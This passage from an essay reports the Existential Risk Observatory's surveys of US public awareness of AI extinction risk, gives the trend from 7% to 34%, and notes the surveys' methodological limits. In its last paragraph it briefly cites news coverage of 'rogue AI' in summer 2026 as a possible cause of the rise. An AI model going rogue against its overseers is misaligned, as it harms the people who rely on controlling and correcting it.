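The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) makes a further case for plain warnings. It argues that greater awareness makes regulation more likely, and that people aware of the risk often support measures as strong as a government-mandated pause. The Observatory measures awareness by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counting those who mention AI, robots or computers unprompted.

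| Survey | Mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The latest survey had 300 participants, so its margin of error is about five percentage points. They came from a paid survey platform, and the Observatory says some did not take every question seriously, so the trend is more informative than the 34% figure. Nobody asked this question in 2016. Awareness then was probably no higher than the 7% measured in December 2022, but that is a guess.

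The steepest part of the rise came after Trippenbach and colleagues had written that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. The Observatory tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and heavy news coverage of rogue AI in the summer of 2026. If that is right, events raised public concern more in eight months than essays had in years, although people who had already come across the argument may have found the news easier to understand.
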